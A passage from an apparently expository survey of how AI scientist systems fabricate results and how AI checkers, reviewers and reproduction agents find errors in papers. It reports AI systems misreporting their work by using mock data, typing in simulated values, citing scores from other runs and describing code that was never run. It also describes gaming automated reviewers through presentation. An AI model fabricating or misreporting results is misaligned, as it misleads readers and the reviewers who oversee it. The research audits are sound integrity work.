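| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | The agent cannot decide | 28.8% |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. When a claim fails in more than one way, FabScore labels it by the earliest failure, in the order data, experiment, result. For example, another Agents4Science submission reported an improvement on real data, but its code created synthetic data and also contained the final scores as typed-in numbers. FabScore counts that as data fabrication only. The shares in the table therefore understate how often the later steps were faulty.

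Chen, Zhao and colleagues also had a language model sort the fabrications by cause. Of the 99 data fabrications, 64.6% used mock data in place of real data, 21.2% misnamed a dataset or named one that does not exist, and 14.1% gave values that conflicted with the data files.

Of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, 44.6% replaced part of the experiment with a simulated or typed-in value, as in the BiCA paper. These cases make up roughly a third of fabrications of all kinds. In another 24.0%, the code calculated a formula or metric wrongly, and in 18.8%, the steps differed from the description or came in a different order. The model classified only 3.5% as ordinary bugs, although some of the wrong formulas were presumably bugs too.

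Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% contradicted a log already in the folder. For example, one paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the saved results file had 2.2. Only 10.2% of the fabrications conflicted with a new run, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues think the systems take shortcuts when their own ideas are too complex for them to implement. This explanation fits the causes, but they did not test it. They could have done so, for instance, by giving one system both easier and harder ideas.

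### Why some sources do so much worse

The papers came from The AI Scientist (2024), MLR-Agent (2025), FARS (2026) and Agents4Science submissions, of which 27 were accepted and 27 rejected. FARS, from the company Analemma, uses separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. The "of decided claims" column in the table below excludes unverifiable claims.

| Source | Claims per paper | Unverifiable | Fabricated, of all claims | Fabricated, of decided claims | Papers with at least one |
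|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 42 | 3.6% | 13.9% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 18 | 7.4% | 50.9% | 55% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 90 | 68.5% | 11.7% | 37% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 51 | 16.5% | 53.6% | 64% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 45 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The rejected submissions alone account for half of all the fabrications, so the overall 21.2% depends heavily on which papers went into the sample.

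The FARS figure may not reflect progress, because the oldest system did better than the 2025 ones and the sources differ in several ways. For example, the AI Scientist papers began from a template, a working program with fixed datasets that the system only had to edit, and none of them contained a data fabrication. MLR-Agent had no template, and most of the data fabrications were in its papers.

The early system was unreliable even with a template. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first version on GPT-4o with a template for recommending films. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings of a method for testing models that uses less computation than the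 standard one, but it left the setting at 2 throughout and never reran the standard method. The new method then appeared to perform better, which Beel and colleagues call impossible by design. These results are mainly of historical interest because they cover only seven papers on one small dataset, produced by a model that is now very old.

Human involvement did not prevent fabrications either. People took part in the Agents4Science submissions, and 70% of those papers had at least one fabrication. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did not analyse what the humans contributed to each paper, and the submissions covered topics their authors chose, so this figure does not show that human help makes fabrication more likely.

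A claim without code counts as unverifiable, so leaving files out lowers a paper's fabrication rate. More than two thirds of the claims in accepted Agents4Science papers were unverifiable. Their fabrication rate is slightly lower than that of The AI Scientist's papers as a share of all claims, but much higher as a share of the claims that could be verified or refuted. FARS saves its files automatically, and according to *Science or Slop?* (2026), 160 of its 166 papers come with code.

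Two other studies separate the causes better, because each holds one thing fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept the set-up the same and changed the agent. They gave three coding agents the same brief guidelines and 13 topics in computer science, and each agent wrote three papers per topic. The authors then compared all 117 papers with their files:

| Agent and model | Experiments planned per paper | Hours per paper | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with too little evidence |
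|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 31% | 26% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 13.2 | 4.1 | 77% | 82% |

So the choice of agent matters a great deal. The agent that planned the most also had the most mismatches between paper and code. Excessive ambition may lead to shortcuts, but three agents are too few to establish this. Codex stayed accurate partly by attempting less. Many of its papers were pilot studies, and one tested a single model on a single small dataset.

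Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, ran five research systems on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected 15 papers from each. The method section matched the code in 14 of the 15 papers from the best system, but in only 3 of the 15 from the worst, AutoResearchClaw. AutoResearchClaw writes the code and the paper in disconnected phases, so its writing agent described algorithms without having seen the code.

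The team could test 12 papers from each system, and the reported scores held up in between 5 and 12 of them, depending on the system. Some failures came from the test itself, because several of AutoResearchClaw's programs needed helper files that were missing when the team reran them. Other failures were real reporting errors. The AI Scientist v2 gives its writing model summaries from every stage of the search, and in four papers the model reported a score from a different run. One of these papers gave 25.39 for a solution that had scored 22.79. Here choosing by score, the fault that Luo and colleagues studied, has become a reporting error that a checker can catch.

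Meng and colleagues built the best system, ScientistOne, and designed it to satisfy the checks in their own audit. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but less so about the size of the gap, because differences between models cannot explain it. Even ScientistOne failed badly once, describing a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model when the code was an ordinary routing program that never called one.

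### What is left when the numbers match

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works similarly to ScientistOne. One agent first links each planned claim to the experiment and files that support it. A second agent writes the paper from that plan, and the system checks the numbers against the files again during revision. This is a real but narrow improvement, and FARS ought to score well on FabScore, which does much the same check from outside.

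The FARS team also recruited volunteer reviewers, most of them PhD students, and gave them the code, logs and raw output. The volunteers flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (27.9%), compared with FabScore's 3 of 30 (10%). These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the volunteers also looked for invented citations and badly designed experiments, and FabScore's result from 30 papers is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 26%.

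Only 7.4% of the 282 reviews described fabricated results, while 22.7% described faulty experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or the omission of unfavourable runs. Checking a paper's numbers against its files does not catch these method errors. Tang and colleagues report that 92.9% of reviews criticised the experiments, most often for covering too few datasets or settings.

### How many mismatches FabScore misses

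To test the tool, Chen, Zhao and colleagues asked six people with AI research experience to check its detections in 30 papers. Two of them examined each detection and agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 detections made with Claude Code as the agent (98.6% precision) and 270 of the 337 made with OpenAI's Codex (80.1%). In most of Codex's false detections, the experts thought the files didn't contain enough evidence to decide the claim, so Codex was treating missing evidence as a contradiction. The team chose Claude Code for the full study.

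The 98.6% figure is a little less reliable than it looks. A single faulty script can cause errors throughout a table, so the 144 detections count as far fewer independent tests. The experts also saw FabScore's verdict and explanation when they judged each claim, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Nobody measured recall, because that would have meant searching the papers for everything the tool had missed, but the Codex results give an upper bound. Both agents examined the same 30 papers, and the experts confirmed 270 of the fabrications that Codex reported, so there were at least 270 to find. Claude Code found 142 real ones, so its recall was at most 53%, assuming the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way. If the same held for the full set, the true share of fabricated claims would be at least about twice the reported 21.2%.

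The study also has no human comparison group, though papers by people contain such mismatches too. *SciCoQA* (2026) presents a test set of them, drawn partly from complaints in code repositories and from attempts to reproduce published work. Without FabScore results for a matched set of human papers, we cannot tell how much worse the AI authors are, or whether FARS is worse at all.

### What acceptance by reviewers is worth

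Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared the AI reviews of Agents4Science submissions with FabScore's detections. FabScore had found 1,027 fabrications in 38 submissions. The reviews raised concerns about 142 of them and missed over 85%. Their detection rate was highest for data fabrications, at 51.9%, and lowest for experiment fabrications, at 10.2%. Of the 49 reviews that caught a fabrication, about 31 did so through contradictions within the paper and only two by comparing the text with the code.

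Counting by claim is a harsh measure of the reviewers, because one sound objection to a paper is enough to make a review adequate, even if it doesn't address 30 other numbers. But 59.3% of accepted submissions also had at least one fabrication, compared with 81.5% of rejected ones. With 27 papers in each group, a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13, Fisher's exact test).

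In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) turned eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, into short specifications and gave these to six AI research systems. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight of the 45 AI-written manuscripts were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37, and the researchers then gave those 10 to people.

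Three human reviewers then read each of those ten papers and mostly recommended rejection. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews, which is not the same as 59% of the papers. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the rate is probably out of date.

Expert reviewers evidently could not be relied on to notice from a manuscript that a system had run no experiments. CycleResearcher only writes text, so any experimental result in its papers did not come from an experiment. Yet the reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of reviews of its papers, the lowest share of any system, compared with every review of the paper from AI Researcher. The ranking itself means little, because there were only ten papers in all and some of the original ICML papers were theoretical or argued a position. Gaddipati and colleagues acknowledge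 that they did not check the experiments behind the manuscripts.

Reviewers who can open the files seem to judge differently. Of the FARS reviews that gave the lowest rating, 43.5% also flagged an integrity problem, compared with 2.0% of those that gave a 6, the acceptance threshold and the highest rating any paper received. Only 16 of the 140 papers averaged a 6, and 14 of those had a single reviewer.

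Zhang and colleagues scored their 117 papers twice, once with an automated reviewer that saw only the manuscript and once with three agents that could also inspect the files. On the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about level with the 5.42 that the same reviewer gave typical human submissions to ICLR. Their average was 0.85 lower when the reviewers had the files. The nine papers on interpretability, one of the 13 topics, fell from 5.06 to 4.22, a typical drop for the machine-learning topics. Part of these drops may come from using different reviewers, since the three agents also differed widely from one another in severity. After their own inspection, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

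## Finding errors by reading papers

Many published papers come without usable code or logs, so a checker often has only the text, formulas, tables and figures. A language model can find many mistakes from these alone, and since 2025 several groups have checked hundreds or thousands of papers this way. Their results are hard to compare because the groups differ on what counts as an error and who confirms it.

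### What a checker can see in a manuscript

A model can compare one part of a paper with another. If the abstract gives an accuracy of 91% and the results table gives 87%, at least one is wrong, although the text alone may not show which. A model can also redo calculations and follow a proof line by line.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a broken proof that the team's checker, built on GPT-5, found in a 2021 paper on graph neural networks. These networks process data made up of nodes joined by links. The proof was meant to show that, under certain conditions, the 2021 paper's network never gives two different graphs the same output. The network's last step pools the values at a graph's end nodes into an unordered collection. The proof assumed that two graphs with the same output must have the same end nodes, with the same values at each. But equal outputs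 only show that the two collections contain the same values, not which node each value came from, so the proof fails at that step.

The checker also caught an error that logic alone would not reveal. A 2018 paper stated that a dataset had 30 million pairs and that the first 15 million were used for training. The dataset has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training data.

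Reading a paper can reveal reporting errors, such as a mismatch between text and table, and method errors, such as a broken proof. But many reporting errors leave no trace in the text. The invented success rate in the BiCA paper, for example, looked unremarkable in print. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a larger example from December 2026, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114 of them. Only three of the nine AI agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The article presents the result as a sign that checking the final manuscript can establish little.

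### Tests with known errors

Measuring a checker's recall requires knowing which errors a paper contains. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a test set of errors that the papers' own authors had admitted. The team started with withdrawn preprints and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers post anonymous criticism of published work. They kept only errors that a reader could identify from the paper alone, and only recent papers, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. This cut about 27,000 candidates to 273. They then looked for an admission from each paper's authors and checked each case by hand, which left 83 papers with 91 errors.

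Of these errors, 37 were wrong equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 were mismatches between text, tables and figures. Only two concerned the experimental set-up, such as a missing control. The authors had retracted their papers over 32 of the errors and published corrections for the other 59.

The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a listed error. No other model found more than 10.1%. Different runs of o3 tended to catch different errors, so four runs together found 37.8%. Over the four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while the weaker GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of those images.

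These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The precision figure was doubtful even then, because Son and colleagues counted every report that did not match one of the 91 listed errors as a false alarm. A published paper can easily contain more than one mistake, but the list averages only 1.1 errors per paper. A perfect checker that reported five real errors in every paper, including all the listed ones, would therefore have a precision of about 22% on SPOT.

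Son and colleagues anticipated this objection. Specialists in mathematics and materials science looked at some of the models' unmatched reports, and the team therefore considers it highly unlikely that many were real errors. The specialists saw misunderstandings a student might have, especially where a paper skipped steps in a derivation or relied on the conventions of its field. So o3 was probably a poor checker, though perhaps not as poor as 6.1% suggests.

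*FLAWS*, which appeared six months after SPOT, takes the opposite approach and plants the errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had practical reasons for this. Authors who withdraw a paper often describe the fault vaguely, and the paper may contain other errors that they never mention. Labelling real errors by hand is also slow. Xi and colleagues therefore took papers from ICML 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 rewrite passages so that one of the central claims no longer held. After filtering out trivial edits, they had 713 flawed versions. Five models then read these and listed the passages most likely to contain an error, with the likeliest first:

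| Model | Error among the top 3 passages | Error among the top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Gemini came last even though it had planted 448 of the errors itself.

Xi and colleagues intend the model to point out suspicious passages for a human reviewer to examine, and a ranked list suits that use. If GPT-5 always lists ten passages, a reviewer who reads them all will read about 26 passages for each planted error found. Reading only the top three lowers this to about 16, but the reviewer finds half as many errors. This kind of accuracy does not measure false alarms, because a model gets the same credit whether or not the other nine passages are sound.

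In October 2026, a team at Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, introduced a benchmark of planted contradictions in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). The team wanted to distinguish fatal errors from ones that hardly matter. They first had a model map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods support one another. They then contradicted a main claim in one copy of the paper, a statement one step removed from a main claim in the next, and statements further removed in later copies. This gave 1,164 flawed copies of 257 papers from five AI conferences.

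The team's own reviewing system goes through the main text in three passes, first making an outline, then taking detailed critical notes, and finally writing the review. With four reviews per copy, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim, roughly four times the rate of the best of three older systems. All the systems did worse on contradictions further from the main claims. Part of the lead came from the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4. One of the older systems improved considerably when the team gave it the same model and the full text, but it still did worse than the team's system.

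Another model, o3, judged whether each review had identified the contradiction. In a trial, it recognised only 86.8% of the correct catches, so the true figure for main claims may be higher, at around 80%. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

### Why planted errors may be easier

Teo and colleagues also tried their system on withdrawn papers, which contain real errors, and it did much worse. It raised a problem similar to the authors' stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of the papers, and matched that reason exactly in 16%. The older systems raised a similar problem in 5% to 18% of the papers.

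One likely reason planted errors are easier to catch than real ones is that a planted error changes a single passage while the rest of the paper still reflects the original version. The checker only has to notice that two passages disagree. An author who makes a real mistake usually believes it and carries it through the calculations, the discussion and the abstract, so the paper is consistent. The checker then needs outside knowledge or a fresh derivation to find the mistake.

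Wording can also reveal a planted error. Teo and colleagues asked people to read 50 of their planted contradictions. The readers thought that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, but that only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

The drop from 70% to 26% exaggerates the difference. The 70% covers only contradictions of a main claim, which are the easiest to find. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, but the reviewing systems were designed for machine-learning conferences. The authors' reasons for withdrawing can also be too vague to match. In one case, the authors cited a flaw in Lemma 9, and the system's review questioned Lemmas 7 and 9, especially "the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9". This did not count as a match under the stricter standard. The looser standard can overcount, because a reviewer who doubts every difficult proof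 will sometimes be right by luck.

The type of error may matter as much as whether somebody planted it. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, ranging from miscalculations and wrong citations to misused definitions in advanced mathematics. Their checker used GPT-5 and found 60% of the errors on average, while the same model scored 39.1% on *FLAWS*. The checker had more stages and was not limited to ten guesses, but many of the errors it looked for were also simpler. Some planted errors are hard to find, such as the deletions that every reviewer missed in Litvak's psychology papers.

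### Errors in published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues built their checker to audit real papers and published the results in December 2025. One call to GPT-5 lists possible mistakes. A second call drops apparent false alarms and marks the mistakes that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A smaller model sorts the mistakes by type, and a further step suggests a correction.

They ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers:

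| Venue | Papers | Reported mistakes per paper, earliest year | Reported mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 mistakes the checker reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They judged the mistakes themselves, which is a weakness, though a smaller one for wrong formulas than for matters of taste. They drew the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake, so its precision on other papers could differ.

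If both test results carried over to the whole sample, the average paper would contain about 3.9 confirmed mistakes and 2.6 more that the checker missed. The estimate of missed mistakes is less certain because it rests on planted errors. Most of the mistakes are small. The human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 potentially substantive, and the checker had marked 62 of those.

The increase over time is harder to interpret. The same checker read the old and new papers, so better detection cannot explain it. Longer papers cannot explain all of it, since the number also rose when the team gave the checker only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The table counts reported mistakes, some of which are false, so a growing share of false reports could also raise the numbers. False reports are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the checker's precision would have had to fall from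 83% on papers from 2021 to about 54% on those from 2025 for the number of real mistakes in NeurIPS papers to have stayed level.

Bianchi and colleagues point to the pressure on authors and reviewers. ICLR received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. Their explanation is plausible, but other things also changed in those years, including the kind of work people submit.

Of the reported mistakes, 54.0% were in formulas or mathematical reasoning, 31.4% were in the text, and the rest were in tables, figures and cross-references. This distribution partly reflects the checker's instructions, which excluded matters of judgement such as experimental design. The checker would therefore miss the unfair comparisons that volunteers found in the FARS papers, and any framework error.

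### Checking the mathematical literature

Mathematics suits this kind of checking because a paper usually contains everything a reader needs to judge it. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

One error was in a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written in 2023, and concerned a subtle calculation he had wondered about for some time. He learned from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain transformations incorrectly. He says that mathematicians are used to such mistakes and rarely correct them in public, although the people who work on the topic know about them.

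Five out of five is encouraging but not much evidence about precision. A checker that was right only 55% of the time would get five in a row right about 5% of the time. The result also doesn't measure recall, because it does not include the errors the AI missed.

A larger study searched for counterexamples. A typical theorem states that every object of some kind has a certain property, so a single object without the property proves it false. Anyone with the right training can check such an example without trusting the model that found it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how he and his colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol pick out the main theorems of recent preprints and look for counterexamples. A further step verified each one and graded its severity:

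| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

A theorem about dividing numbers might fail in an edge case because its author forgot to exclude zero. The method cannot detect a faulty proof if the theorem is true, so it probably misses many gaps that a careful referee would object to.

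The fall in major errors coincided with a change in authors' habits. In August and September, over a quarter of preprints acknowledged some use of AI. Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation for the fall is that some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed the errors it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they now do this.

There are several reasons not to treat the fall as proof that AI checks work. First, the numbers are small. The two percentages for major errors come from 39 of 656 papers and two of 137. Chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The rise in papers with no counterexample is much too large to be due to chance.

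Gehrunger also raises the possibility that models find it harder to spot errors in AI-written arguments, which are more common in recent papers. Some of the errors would then still be there, undetected. Disclosed use of AI also seems too rare to explain the whole change. If a quarter of authors had removed every major error from their papers, the rate would have dropped from 5.95% to about 4.5%. Either many more authors use AI to check their papers than disclose it, or something else contributed.

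Even if authors' checks caused the whole drop, the true error rate may have fallen by less than the measured one. An author who checks a draft with a model similar to MathArena's removes the errors that such a model can find and leaves the others, so MathArena's later check of the paper is not an independent test.

### The astrophysics dispute

In November 2026, Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, announced on X that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He wrote that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 of them and checked thousands in more depth. He described the errors as widely cited and mostly uncorrected.

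*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined the project's website and found that the 50,000 papers had received only a shallow screening for signs of paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), leftover chatbot phrases, copied text, retractions and forgotten notes such as "TODO". This screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a much smaller group made up of the 200 most-cited papers and 459 that the project added in a later pass.

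The project examined 659 papers in detail, about 1.3% of the roughly 50,000 it had screened, and reported 872 major errors in them, an average of 1.3 per paper. Dividing the errors by all the screened papers would give a rate of about one per 57 papers, but most of those papers were never examined in detail. If the reports are correct, major errors are common in the field's most influential papers. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in only a quarter to a third of AI papers. The fields and definitions differ, but such a high rate in papers that thousands of specialists have read is a reason to suspect the project's checker.

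Durrett is a computer scientist who works with astronomers at a research institute for AI and cosmology. He asked a colleague there, the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey of the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the errors in papers Torrey already knew.

The first error on the list concerned a 2015 paper on the mass-metallicity relation, the tendency of heavier galaxies to contain a larger share of elements heavier than helium. Astronomers estimate that share from a galaxy's light using a conversion formula called a calibration, and different calibrations give different answers. In the paper, Ma, Hopkins and colleagues reported that their simulations matched how the relation changed over cosmic time. According to the audit, the match depended on using different calibrations for galaxies from different periods.

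Torrey agreed that "simulations match observations" was perhaps a generous description, but he thought the evidence supported it and did not consider it an error. He also objected that the audit's replacement claim was barely readable and relied on a single calibration, PP04, which the field generally avoids doing because every calibration is known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he co-wrote one of the works that the website lists as criticism of it.

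That entry is a dispute about whether a comparison was fair, which depends on how specialists treat the data. Other entries have a more definite answer. The fourth, for instance, concerns a 2018 paper on simulating exploding stars. According to the audit, a correction applied separately to each neighbouring region breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the authors claim. Someone who knows the method can settle this by working through the equations. Counting both kinds of entry as "major errors" makes the total hard to interpret.

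Durrett concludes that many of the 872 entries are the AI's errors and that human experts could spot them quickly. He supports the general aim of using AI to correct the literature, but says that in this case people ended up spending their time on the AI's mistakes. His examples show that somebody should have checked the list before publishing the total. They aren't a sound basis for estimating how much of the list is wrong, because Torrey looked at only a few entries and chose papers he knew. Specialists could estimate the share of real errors to within ten percentage points by judging about 100 entries picked at random.

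Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported in August that AI agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. The astrophysics list may also contain many real errors, but a reader can't tell which of its entries are real errors without redoing the work.

### Reviewers that presentation can fool

An AI reviewer that gives a paper an overall score is easier to mislead than an error checker, which identifies a specific mistake that someone can then confirm or reject. Ananya reported on this weakness in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (July 2026), and tests by Teo and colleagues confirmed that authors can still manipulate automated reviewers.

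Xi and colleagues summarise earlier work with similar findings. In 2024, Ye and colleagues found that authors could easily influence reviews written by language models, and that the models favoured papers by well-known researchers. Human judges have similar faults. In a randomised trial by Goldberg and colleagues, people rating the quality of reviews gave too much weight to style over substance.

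The instructions given to a model affect how well it finds errors. In 2023, Liu and Shah planted errors in 13 short papers and found that GPT-4 did badly when they asked it to review a paper, but better when they asked it to look for errors. A general review spreads the model's effort over novelty, clarity and importance as well as correctness. More recent systems focus more on correctness. Teo and colleagues found that their reviewer commented on validity more often than human reviewers did, while the humans wrote more about clarity and novelty. This is a reason to use both, although a comment about validity can still be wrong. When the team asked authors about the reviews of their own papers, the authors disagreed most with the weaknesses that the system had listed. They may have been defending their work, or the system may have been wrong.

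Manipulation matters more when the paper comes from an AI scientist system that must satisfy an automated reviewer, as ScientistTwo must. If better presentation raises the review score more easily than better experiments do, such a system will tend to improve the presentation, even if nobody intends it to.

### Who checks the flags

Checking a paper with AI costs the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to find errors in papers, between 15 cents and a few dollars. About 10% of the errors its system reports are false positives, according to a news report quoted in the blogger lennxa's *ai checks papers for errors*. A subject expert has to check each reported error, and Steve Newman, the software engineer who founded the project, calls finding these experts the project's biggest bottleneck.

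Lennxa considers the 10% a small problem, since the tool only has to do more good than harm. This is reasonable judging by the error rate alone, as the tool would find nine real errors for each false alarm. But an expert would have to examine all ten reports, because they don't know in advance which one is false. Experts would have to do the same even for a checker that was never wrong, until people had reason to trust it.

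The audit of AI papers produced about 11,700 reports, or 4.7 for each of its 2,500 papers. If a specialist spent ten minutes on each report, checking them all would take around 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. About 330 of those hours would be spent on false alarms, and most of the rest on confirming small mistakes. This is one reason to have a checker rank its reports by importance. The share of false alarms would be higher on papers with fewer errors, because there would be fewer real errors to report.

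When an outsider runs the audit, this work falls on people who did not ask for it. Torrey had to examine claims about other people's papers because the claims were already circulating in public. A correct report can also miss the most important error. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a document with a counterexample to a lemma in one of his papers, and suspected that its sender had used AI. The lemma was false, but the theorem did not need it. The document did not mention that an earlier passage incorrectly described a definition used in every later result in that part of the paper. The journal's referee had apparently missed this as well.

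Gehrunger suggests that authors run an AI check on a manuscript before they post it, and on their older papers too. The author then has to deal with the false alarms but also benefits from the real errors it finds, and can usually dismiss a bad objection faster than a stranger could. Castillo-Ramirez, for example, was well placed to judge the AI's objection, which concerned a calculation he already had doubts about.

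## Finding errors by rerunning code

A checker that has a study's code can rerun the experiment and compare the result with the reported number. If they differ, the error may be in the paper or in the agent's attempt to reproduce it. Most published totals of failed reproductions combine the two.

### Where a reproduction can fail

An automated reproduction has six steps:

1. The agent extracts the claims, such as "the method scores 72% on this dataset, three points above the baseline". A paper can state a claim too vaguely to test. An agent can also divide a clear paper in arbitrary ways. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* (2026), twelve runs over four papers met all 158 of the targets they had set themselves, but repeated runs split the same paper into different targets. A score such as "40% of claims reproduced" depends on that split.
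2. The agent obtains the code, the data and any trained models. Authors may have left files out, sometimes because the data are private. The agent may pick the wrong dataset from several similar ones.
3. The agent rebuilds the environment, meaning the software that the code needs in order to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists typical problems. Some scripts looked for data in a folder on the author's own computer, such as D:/Dropbox, and others used functions that had changed in newer versions of a package. Several needed the statistics program Stata, which the agent's machine did not have. That is hardly the paper's fault.
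4. The agent runs the experiments. The code may crash, or need more computing power than the agent has. An agent that gets stuck may shrink the experiment, or repair the code in a way that changes what it tests.
5. The agent compares the new numbers with the printed ones. If the paper gives no margin of error, nobody can say how close is close enough. The agent may also miss a difference in units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data.
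6. The agent, or a separate judge, gives a verdict on each claim. A claim is contradicted only if somebody completed a fair test of it and got a different answer. If the test never ran, the right verdict is "inconclusive".

A summary that counts only the reproduced claims puts a missing file and a false result in the same category.

### The audit of ICML's oral papers

In July 2026, the company SAI published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at that year's ICML conference, about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI's system reads each paper as a reviewer would, then downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the text. SAI sells such audits, so it benefits commercially when papers do badly. One of its founders, Chenhao Tan of the University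 of Chicago, also co-wrote the MechEvalAgent paper.

Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code. According to 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, 92 papers had at least five claims that the system could check. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them, and more than 80% in only eight. (机器之心 gives the same 34 and eight out of 105 completed reruns, which lowers the shares slightly, from 37% and 9% to 32% and 8%.)

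Of the 92 papers, 58 scored 40% or less. 程 opens his article by saying that these 58 can no longer be reproduced, though he later warns that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud. The median score was 28% to 30%, but a claim counted against a paper even if SAI's system had never run the experiment, had stopped it early or had lacked the hardware for it. Without those cases, 机器之心 reports, the median rises to between 42% and 50%. The remaining failures include both code that would not run and code that ran but gave a different number. Four papers depended on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun those experiments now, though the results may well have been correct.

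Cost explains some of the gaps, because few reviewers could spend thousands of dollars checking someone else's paper. SAI estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's list prices. The median was about $8,900, 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

Some of the findings are much firmer than the overall score. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The released model had 6.31% of its parameters trained, about eight times as many. Anyone can confirm this reporting error. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the published code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table. This shows only that the table has no support in the published files.

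### Reproducing 2,226 papers in 19 days

A much larger project began in the same month. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce ICML 2026 papers. Participants published logbooks of their work. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes these as records of the experiments, simplifications, failures and results. The first 750 people to sign up could receive $20 each in computing credit, compared with SAI's median of $8,900 for one oral paper.

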